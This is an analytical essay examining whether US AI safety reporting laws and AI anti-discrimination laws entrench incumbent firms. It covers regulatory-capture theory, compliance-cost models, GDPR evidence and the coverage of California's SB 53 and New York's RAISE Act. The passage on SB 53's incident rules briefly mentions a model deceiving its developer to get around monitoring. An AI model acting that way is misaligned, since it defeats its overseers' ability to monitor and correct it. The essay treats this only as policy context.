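# Do AI Safety and Anti-Discrimination Rules Serve Incumbents? The Regulatory Capture Argument Examined

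## What regulatory capture means and which AI rules are accused of it

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railroads, airlines and trucking, and critics of AI laws now apply it to the companies that build AI. In a prominent accusation on 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

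Sacks claimed that Anthropic spreads fear to get rules that suit it, and that the resulting rules hurt startups. The first claim is about motive and the second is about effect, and either could be true without the other.

### The exchange between Sacks and Clark

Before joining the White House, Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal in its early days, then a founder, a venture investor through his firm Craft Ventures, and a host of the podcast All-In, according to Fortune (2025). He kept investments in AI while advising the president on it. In a September 2025 letter, critics in the Senate called him "deeply invested" in companies his decisions could affect, and noted that the White House had waived ethics restrictions so that he could keep those holdings (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). A government-ethics scholar quoted by Michigan Public (2025) called the waivers a sham. The New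 York Times reviewed hundreds of his investments and concluded that he stood to benefit personally from the job, which Sacks denied. He left the post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported. That September he was still warning of a "bid for regulatory capture", and had added OpenAI as a second target, in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

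His original target was an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, whom Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, describes as a former technology journalist. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), which began as a conference speech in Berkeley, compares society to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that this time the creatures are real. Clark wrote that he was afraid because Anthropic's newest model sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool, and because AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

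The essay's few policy proposals concern disclosure. Clark urged the public to force AI companies to share economic data, to monitor their platforms for harm to mental health and to children, and to publish details about misaligned systems, meaning systems whose goals diverge from what people want. He did not call for requiring a licence to train or release a model, the kind of rule that most plainly keeps competitors out. A suspicious reader could cite his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", but this is weak evidence of a strategy.

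The essay may have been only the immediate trigger for the quarrel. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, a California safety law, appears to have been a key catalyst, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025), which drew on Bloomberg's coverage. Clark called the criticism "perplexing". He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and would have preferred a federal rule, and he asked whether Sacks had published his own approach to federal regulation.

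*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" while acknowledging that Greylock had invested in it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in a single word. All four men, whether they supported or disputed the accusation, had ties to AI companies that gave them a stake in the argument.

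### Agencies that drift and rules that firms seek

In its older sense, capture means that an agency starts out independent and drifts towards the industry it oversees. The classic document is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads could be useful to them because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision, and that with age it would become more inclined "to take the business and railroad view of things". The political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein developed this idea of the ageing regulator in the 1950s. But the letter is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that it records what one interested observer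 predicted and offers no direct evidence of what the commission then did.

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) described capture at an earlier stage, when firms seek a rule from the start. Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He allowed for exceptions that burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

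Stigler began from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm shares. An industry can ask the state to use that power to pay it a subsidy, control the entry of new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy, so it attracts the competitors that established firms want to avoid. Barriers to entry don't have this problem, so Stigler proposed that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

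The theory also has to explain why voters tolerate capture when they outnumber firms. Each firm has a great deal at stake in a rule while each voter has very little, so firms organise and pay for campaigns, and most voters have no reason to learn the details.

Stigler tested part of this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He related each state's limit to the number of trucks per 1,000 farm workers, the average length of a railroad haul and the share of roads with a good surface. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where rail hauls were longer. He took the second result as a sign of railroad influence, since trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances. The three variables together accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks.

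A public-spirited regulator might have produced the same pattern. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, notes in its review of the criticisms that long rail hauls may be typical of thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. It adds that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing it, and that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". The deregulation of airlines and trucking within a decade also fit his theory poorly.

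Stigler argued that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, and he did not hold that the largest firms always gain the most from regulation. His example was the oil import quota of 1959, which gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. People who cite Stigler to show that AI rules must favour the largest firms leave out this part of his argument.

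Still, the argument has serious defenders outside the industry. The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, contends that statutes written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, because a badly designed rule benefits a few organised companies while its costs are spread over everyone else. He expects the largest technology firms to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm and contract law. This is a reason to suspect any AI statute, but whether a particular one fits the pattern depends on its text and history.

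Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture. They define it as an industry's intentional action directing regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Someone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that move. Showing a motive isn't enough, nor is showing that some firm gained, since nearly every rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss concede that a standard this high may miss real cases. Their definition also covers an industry's success in weakening or removing a rule that serves the public.

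### Bootleggers and Baptists

Motive is also a poor guide because sincere and self-interested groups can support the same rule. The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. He offered an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they gain customers when the bars are closed. The Baptists give the law a public justification, the bootleggers profit from it, and politicians who vote for it please both groups.

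Finding a bootlegger in the coalition therefore does not refute the Baptists. The bootleggers' profits don't show whether Sunday closing reduces drinking. Nor does a campaigner's sincerity show that a rule is good, because a sincere campaigner can bring about a rule that does little except enrich somebody. In Anthropic's case, Clark might be truly frightened and still support a law that burdens startups, or he might be calculating and still support one that benefits the public.

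The two groups disagree over details. Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers want to limit competition but not consumption, so they would not support a ban on drinking itself. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned cleaner coal, to install costly scrubbers that remove pollutants from smoke. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern states, because their western competitors lost much of the advantage of selling cleaner coal.

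Yandle listed some clues that such an alliance is at work, including rules that prescribe one technology, stricter requirements for new plants than for old ones, and grandfather clauses, which exempt existing firms. A coverage threshold, the level of computing power, training cost or revenue above which an AI law applies, can instead favor smaller developers by exempting them. Sacks's accusation differs from the original story because he casts one company as both bootlegger and Baptist. Yandle had found something similar in climate politics, where he saw bootleggers "in Baptist costumes".

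### Safety reporting laws and anti-discrimination laws

Critics level the capture charge at two different kinds of AI rules. The first, safety reporting laws, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, require these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Neither law requires companies to get permission before releasing a model. Critics suspect that large developers can easily handle the paperwork, or already do most of it, while a challenger would have to build a compliance department. Some officials object as much to how the rules are being made as to what they require. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI,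 accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

Anti-discrimination laws address a different danger, that an automated system will, without lawful justification, treat people worse because of their race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Colorado's SB 24-205, which the state enacted in 2024 and has since repealed, was the broadest American example. It placed duties on developers of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or insurance, and on deployers, the businesses that use those systems. A typical deployer would be an employer that ranks applicants with software from a specialist vendor.

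This second family of rules involves frontier developers only in part, mainly when someone uses their general-purpose models to make or guide such decisions. The incumbents who might gain from an anti-discrimination law, or from a weak one, are therefore more likely to be established sellers of hiring, lending or tenant-screening software than Anthropic or OpenAI. An employer or landlord that only uses the software has different interests from the vendor, and may want the vendor to carry as much of the duty as possible. Critics who say "Big AI" writes its own rules overlook these differences.

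### Five questions inside one accusation

For either family, the charge that a rule protects incumbents, the firms already established in a market, contains several separate claims. They call for different kinds of evidence:

1. Do incumbents want the rule?
2. Did they shape it?
3. Does it cost their rivals more than it costs them?
4. Is enforcement friendly to them?
5. Would the rule be worth having anyway?

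Public endorsements and lobbying records are evidence of what incumbents want, although a company may endorse a mild law to prevent a harsher one. Incumbents' influence is harder to trace, because a firm can lobby hard for a bill without changing its text. Tracing it requires drafts, amendments and some knowledge of who asked for what.

Economists speak of raising rivals' costs when a firm gains from a measure that burdens its competitors more than itself, which can happen without anyone intending it. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, gives federal drug approval as an example, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and established manufacturers can afford it far more easily than small innovators can, even if the requirement benefits patients on balance. Moss and Carpenter, in the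 *Conclusion* to their volume, likewise warn against inferring capture just because large firms do well under a rule.

Capture can also happen during enforcement, as Olney suggested when he predicted that the railroad commission would grow more sympathetic to the railroads as it aged. A law that no company wanted can come to suit the largest ones if regulators depend on them for information or future jobs. The state safety laws are too new to provide much evidence of this.

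Moss and Carpenter offer a simple way to judge whether a rule is worth having despite industry influence, the question that capture arguments most often skip. Let B stand for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, and C for what the public loses through capture. The rule is worth having if B − K − C is at or above some minimum, which for simplicity can be zero. Suppose a reporting law prevents harm worth 100, costs 40 to run and obey, and loses another 20 because companies bent it in their favour. The public is still ahead by 40. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture, and reserve the term strong capture for cases where C is large enough to wipe out the net benefit, which they suspect are rare. There is a case for repealing or entirely replacing a strongly captured rule, but the better remedy for weak capture is to identify what causes the loss and amend the law.

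## How compliance costs can favour large firms

Anyone who argues that incumbents gain from an AI law has to explain how a firm can benefit from a rule it pays to comply with. Economists offer two explanations. A rule may raise a rival's production costs more than the firm's own, which lets the firm raise its price or take the rival's customers. Or a rule may cost every company about the same amount, which smaller ones can't afford.

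Suppose a law makes each company spend $2 million a year on lawyers, audits and reports. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 million, and 0.02 percent for one that takes in $10 billion. The burden is heavier for the small company, but the large one has also lost $2 million. It gains only if the burden on other companies raises prices or reduces the number of competitors enough to make up for that loss.

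### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this way of harming competitors with predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells at a loss until its rivals leave the market. The predator loses money on every sale, usually makes more sales than its victim, and can only hope to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs is profitable immediately, even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs produces less. It can also cost the dominant firm very little, as in their example of a mandatory product standard that the firm already meets. They treated regulation as one of several ways to raise rivals' costs, along with boycotts, exclusive contracts with distributors and industry-wide wage agreements.

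Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors that accept it. When the fringe's costs rise, it sells less, and more of the demand goes to the dominant firm. The strategy pays if the price the dominant firm can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. For a small change, this condition comes to:

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − s) × η))

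Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities ε and η are the percentages by which buyers cut their purchases and the fringe expands its output when the price rises by 1 percent. If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities equal 1, the right-hand side is one third. The firm then gains from a rule that raises its average cost by less than a third as much as the fringe's marginal cost.

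Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), a study of companies that support climate regulation, uses a model with just two firms. Its proofs imply a similar result, that a firm profits from a stricter rule when its cost per unit rises by less than half as much as its competitor's. In both models, a firm does not profit if the rule hurts its rival only somewhat more.

These models deal with variable costs, which grow with output. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs of this kind. Much of the cost of complying with a safety reporting law is closer to fixed, since writing a safety plan takes about as much work for a model with a million users as for one with a hundred million. An anti-discrimination law that required a new assessment for each customer would add more to variable costs.

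Salop and Scheffman also found that when barriers already keep newcomers out, a measure that raises every firm's costs equally can still increase the industry's profits. This happens only if the cost of an extra unit rises by more than the average cost and customers keep buying at the higher price. Frontier AI has such a barrier, because training a model takes vast amounts of computing power. But paperwork that costs the same however much a company sells raises the average cost without raising the cost of an extra unit, so it could help incumbents only by reducing the number of firms.

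### A worked example

Suppose identical firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The price falls by one for every unit they produce in total, and the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the cost of making a unit is 100. If n firms each sell q units, the price exceeds the unit cost by a margin of 100 − nq. A firm that makes more sells more but lowers the price of every unit it sells, and it earns the most when its output equals this margin. So q = 100 − nq, which gives q = 100/(n+1). Each firm earns its output times its margin, or (100/(n+1))², before fixed costs.

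Now suppose entering the market costs 100. With nine firms, each earns (100/10)² = 100, just enough to cover the entry cost. A tenth firm would bring earnings down to about 83 each, so it stays out.

A new law then costs every firm 44, so a company considering entry now needs to earn 144. With eight firms each would earn only about 123, and with seven each earns (100/8)² = 156.25, so the market supports seven. An incumbent that paid its entry cost before the law took effect has only the 44 left to pay and keeps 156.25 − 44 = 112.25, more than the 100 it earned before. Its customers are worse off because total output falls from 90 to 87.5 and the price rises by 2.5.

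If the law exempts entrants, they face the old entry cost of 100 and nine firms remain. A covered incumbent earns 100 − 44 = 56. The same compliance cost therefore raises the incumbent's profit by 12.25 or lowers it by 44, depending on whether entrants must pay it too. This is why the exemptions in the AI safety laws matter so much to the capture argument.

The result is also sensitive to other assumptions:

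| Version of the example | Firms without the law | Firms with the law | Incumbent's earnings without the law | Incumbent's earnings with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine firms have already paid to enter | 9 | 9 | 100 | 56 |
| Compliance costs incumbents 10 and entrants 44 | 9 | 7 | 100 | 146 |
| Entry costs 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1,111 | 1,067 |
| Entry costs 1,000, compliance costs 120, and only one firm has entered | 2 | 1 | 1,111 | 2,380 |

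The first row shows why it matters whether firms have already paid their entry costs. A firm can't recover that money by leaving, so it stays as long as its earnings cover compliance. If all nine firms have already paid, the law drives out none of them and each loses 44. Incumbents gain only if some of their competitors are still deciding whether to enter. In the original version, at most seven firms can have entered before the law.

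The gain of 12.25 also depends on rounding to a whole number of firms. If a fraction of a firm could enter, entry would continue until each firm earned exactly 144, and the incumbent would keep 100 after compliance, the same as before. A safer conclusion is that a rule covering every firm can leave incumbents about as well off as before, while customers pay for it through higher prices. Incumbents make a large and dependable gain only if they can comply more cheaply than entrants, as in the second row. A frontier developer that already writes safety plans for its own reasons might be in this position.

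The example also leaves out the benefits the rule is meant to produce. If safety reports made customers more willing to use a product, demand would rise. Salop and Scheffman accept that buyers may then be better off even at a higher price.

Frontier AI looks more like the third row, where entry is so expensive that only two firms can survive. Both earn enough to absorb a compliance cost of 44, so it reduces their profits without deterring either. Similarly, $2 million would add only 0.2 percent to the costs of a challenger that had to spend $1 billion on computing power. Anyone who claims that a reporting law will keep such a challenger out has to show that it was already very close to staying out. The critics' best reply is based on the last row, where a cost just large enough to stop the second firm leaves a monopoly. Deterrence is therefore less likely where entry is expensive, but more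 harmful when it happens.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The law limits how companies collect, share and use personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. It applies to anyone who handles the data of EU residents, including small developers abroad.

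Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the GDPR's effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting and audience measurement. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site connected to. One week after enforcement began, sites had cut their use of vendors by about 15 percent. The vendors' market had also become more concentrated by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17 percent for all vendors together, from 146 to 171, which is still very low, and 25 percent for advertising vendors.

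Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in concentration. Among the other vendors, concentration fell by 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose whether or not sites asked visitors for consent, which points to websites' choices rather than users'. They suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems legally safer.

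By the end of 2018, concentration across all vendors had returned to its starting level, though in advertising it was still 6.3 percent higher. The increase may have faded because websites overreacted at first, or because they relaxed when they saw little enforcement. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The study can't establish the reason, because websites had been adding vendors for years before the law and there was no clean control group. It also has no data on vendors' prices, so it shows that market shares changed but not that any vendor used the change to charge more.

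Among AI rules, anti-discrimination laws are the closest parallel. An employer who fears liability for biased hiring software may choose the best-known vendor even if a smaller vendor's product is equally fair, just as websites kept Google. Safety reporting laws are less likely to have this effect because they put the duties on the developer and add little legal risk for its customers.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and reduced the entry of new ones by 47.2 percent. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

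Janßen and colleagues explain the two effects by sunk costs, as in the worked example. The owner of an existing app knows what it earns and compares this with the cost of making it comply, so the apps that disappear are mostly ones that hardly anyone uses. A developer with a new idea has to cover the cost of building the app as well as the cost of compliance, and doesn't know whether it will succeed. Deterring these developers therefore prevents successes as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. The researchers used a model of demand and entry to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about 32 percent. They did not estimate the value of the gain in privacy.

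Because the law applied almost everywhere, the study also had no unaffected group for comparison. Entry also fell by about half in Apple's App Store, which makes a change in Google's own policies an unlikely cause. But the capture argument also requires incumbents to benefit, and the study didn't test whether the owners of established apps earned more as a result of the fall in entry.

These numbers are weak evidence about frontier developers. Before the GDPR, about 200,000 new apps entered the Play Store each quarter, and many were so cheap to build that a modest legal bill could make them not worth launching. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model. The study is a better guide to small firms that build a hiring or lending product on someone else's model, since they too can enter cheaply and can't predict which products will succeed. A law that covered them in full could plausibly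 deter many of them from entering.

### Do small firms really pay the most?

The worked example has a single fixed cost, but real companies face thousands of rules, many of which exempt small firms. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated the combined burden of these rules by looking at the work companies pay their staff to do. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then applied the ratings to a government survey of wages and occupations covering about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. They found that the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on compliance under their narrowest definition and 3.33 percent under their broadest, which includes tax work.

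Firms with around 500 employees spent the highest share of their wage bill on compliance. Their share was about 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and about 18 percent higher than that of the largest. Trebbi and Zhang repeat these figures in the published version. Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes. Small firms are exempt from some rules but lose exemptions as they grow. Beyond about 500 employees, economies of scale reduce the share because large firms can give the work to specialists. The researchers found no sign that lighter enforcement against small or large firms explained the pattern.

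A startup that regulation spares while it is small may thus face compliance costs later, when it is big enough to challenge an incumbent. Fortune (2024) called this a "big hill to climb" for businesses that want to expand. The study also leaves out some costs that may burden newcomers most, including the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. It excludes payments to outside lawyers and consultants as well, although industry surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite put these at only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing.

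The figure of 500 employees does not apply to AI safety laws, because their coverage thresholds are not based on headcount. A company with a small staff could cross one by training a single very large model. Compliance costs may well still peak for companies of intermediate size, though. If they do, the most disadvantaged company is likely to be one that has just crossed the threshold, has never had a compliance department, and competes with companies that have had one for years.

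Economists also disagree about whether regulation reduces the number of new businesses across the economy. Trebbi and colleagues cite Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon among those who link regulation to falling entry and rising concentration in the United States. Their argument rests on large firms' advantage in spreading compliance costs, and they stress looking at small and large firms separately.

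Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, found that rising federal regulation could not explain the long decline in business dynamism. They compared measures of dynamism, such as the rate at which new workplaces open, with RegData, a dataset that counts the federal regulatory restrictions on each industry.

The count is a crude measure. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?* objects that RegData gives a rule about hanging up a poster the same weight as one that requires power plants to install billions of dollars' worth of scrubbers. The institute campaigns against regulation, but the objection is sound. An industry-wide total can also hide the shift from small firms to large ones that Gutiérrez and Philippon describe. Neither side's findings come close to settling the AI case, because both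 concern the accumulated effect of many rules over decades. An economy-wide average could be near zero even if one badly designed law shut newcomers out of one industry.

### Which firms lobby for regulation

If large firms gain from fixed compliance costs, we would expect some of them to lobby for stricter rules. For example, when Congress debated giving the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, the market leader Philip Morris supported the bill and its smaller rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", as Macedoni and Weinberger recount in an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

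In *Lobbying for Regulations*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) tested whether the pattern is general. In their model, a rule that raises fixed costs drives out the least productive firms, and the largest survivors can gain more from those firms' exit than they spend on compliance. No firm in the model supports a rule that raises only the cost of each unit sold, such as a tax on each packet of cigarettes.

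To find out what companies wanted, the two economists used the reports that American lobbyists must file. The reports describe the subject of the lobbying but often don't state which side the company took. Searching for words such as "support" can mislead, since a company may support a resolution to cancel a rule. The economists therefore classified about 3,000 reports by hand and trained a program to sort the rest, with about 86 percent accuracy. Among firms with similar amounts of capital, those at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support strict regulation than those at the 25th. The link was stronger in concentrated industries, where the remaining firms gain more when a competitor leaves.

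The direction of this result is more believable than its size. In Macedoni and Weinberger's 2024 draft, which did not hold capital constant in its main estimate, a firm with ten times the sales was only about 0.3 percentage points more likely to support regulation. The draft's main method counted 33,203 reports in favour of stricter rules and 1,086 against, or about 97 percent in favour, but Klement's *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, a newsletter for investors, gives a share of about two-thirds, apparently from the later version. The share evidently depends on how the program classifies ambiguous reports.

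Most reports state no clear position, and companies may prefer to keep quiet about rules they are trying to stop. Spending on climate policy gives a different impression of what business wants. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026) estimate in *Corporate Climate Lobbying* that listed American firms spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate measures and $195,000 lobbying for them. The opponents are more carbon-intensive and the supporters produce more green innovation, so firms seem to take sides based on what a particular rule would cost them.

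Macedoni and Weinberger considered other reasons large firms might support regulation, such as wanting to shape the rules or look responsible. The link between firm size and support for regulation remained after they controlled for lobbying expenditure, research spending and ratings of social and environmental conduct. But these are rough measures of motive and can't be used to separate cynical supporters from sincere ones. More small firms closed in more heavily regulated industries, but the economists don't claim to have proved that regulation was the cause.

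Klement connects the finding to AI and to the suspicion that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for regulation to limit his competitors. The data do not closely match that case, because they end in 2020, before the AI laws in dispute, and cover publicly traded companies, so even the small firms in the sample are established businesses with lobbyists.

The study suggests that frontier developers would tend to support regulation, given their size and the concentration of their industry. But among firms of the same size, those with heavy investment in equipment, high debt and assets that are hard to put to other uses tended to oppose it, because they find it harder to adapt. A developer that relies mainly on its software and research staff would adapt more easily than one that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, so the two could reasonably take opposite sides on the same bill.

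## Which developers the safety reporting laws cover

In the worked example, a compliance cost raised an incumbent's profit if newcomers also had to pay the cost, and lowered the profit if they were exempt. Whether the American safety laws exempt newcomers depends on definitions that supporters and critics both tend to simplify.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it and convened a working group on frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). SB 53 followed and has been in force since 1 January 2026. In March 2026, Governor Hochul signed a version of New York's RAISE Act that copies much of SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

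All three measures start from the computing power used to train a model, with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, estimate that a training run of that size cost roughly $100 million in 2023, when researchers proposed the threshold. The table below is based on the texts in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), both from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, and in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

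| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (since January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training cost | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Fine-tuning another company's model | Covered from 3 × 10²⁵ operations, if it costs more than $10 million | Counts towards the 10²⁶ | Counts towards the 10²⁶ |
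| Duties on every covered developer | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, signed compliance statement, whistleblower protection | Short transparency report, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | Short transparency report, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | None | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, anonymous channel for staff | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, ownership filing, share of the regulator's costs |
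| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Highest civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation, only for developers above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million per violation, only for developers above $500 million |

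SB 1047 was by far the most demanding of the three. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could be shut down promptly and write a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. No agency would have had to approve the release, but the attorney general could have sued. A company with no revenue would have had the same duties as Google. The bill also put duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, while SB 53 and RAISE bind only model developers, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, points out.

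The original RAISE Act resembled SB 1047. It required yearly audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The amendments removed the audits, the ban and the distillation clause and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Removing the audits and the ban helped the largest developers as much as anyone, but removing the distillation clause mainly helped companies trying to catch up, because distillation is a cheap way to do it.

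The penalties also became lighter for the largest companies. SB 1047's fines applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and would have grown with the cost of training the model. The maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train and $100 million for one that cost $1 billion. SB 53 has a flat limit of $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million a year, but about 0.0015 percent for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026.

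### Three invented developers

Briar is a ten-person start-up that sells a legal assistant. It takes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further on specialised material. The model has 100 billion parameters, and Briar uses a billion tokens (fragments of words) of contracts and court decisions. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed by multiplying these two numbers by six, which gives 6 × 10²⁰. Briar would have to do about 170,000 times as much training of its own to reach the threshold. On the most natural reading of SB 53, Briar has no obligations under the law.

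Calder, a laboratory, has raised $2 billion from investors and spent $150 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its revenue last year was $20 million. Because investment doesn't count as revenue, SB 53 treats Calder as a frontier developer but not a "large" one. When Calder releases the model, it must publish its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It can put all this in the model card, a description that developers commonly publish with a new model.

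Calder must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition is narrow. For example, theft of the model's parameters counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without actual harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Calder may not make materially misleading statements about this risk or retaliate against safety staff who report it.

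Dunmore trained its model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and had $3 billion in revenue last year. It has all of Calder's duties and several more. It must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and every three months it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must also give its staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. Dunmore largely decides what to promise in its framework, but it breaks the law if it fails to follow it.

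A change of ownership could give Calder the same duties as Dunmore, because the revenue test includes affiliates. The law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. The statute counts only those who control the developer or share a controlling owner with it, so an ordinary minority stake shouldn't matter. But if a company with $500 million in revenue bought Calder outright, Calder would take on the full set of duties.

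SB 1047 would have treated the two laboratories alike. Calder's training run cost more than $100 million, so Calder would have needed the shutdown capability, the yearly audit and everything else the bill required. The vetoed bill supports the capture argument more than the other California measure does.

### Are smaller companies "completely exempt"?

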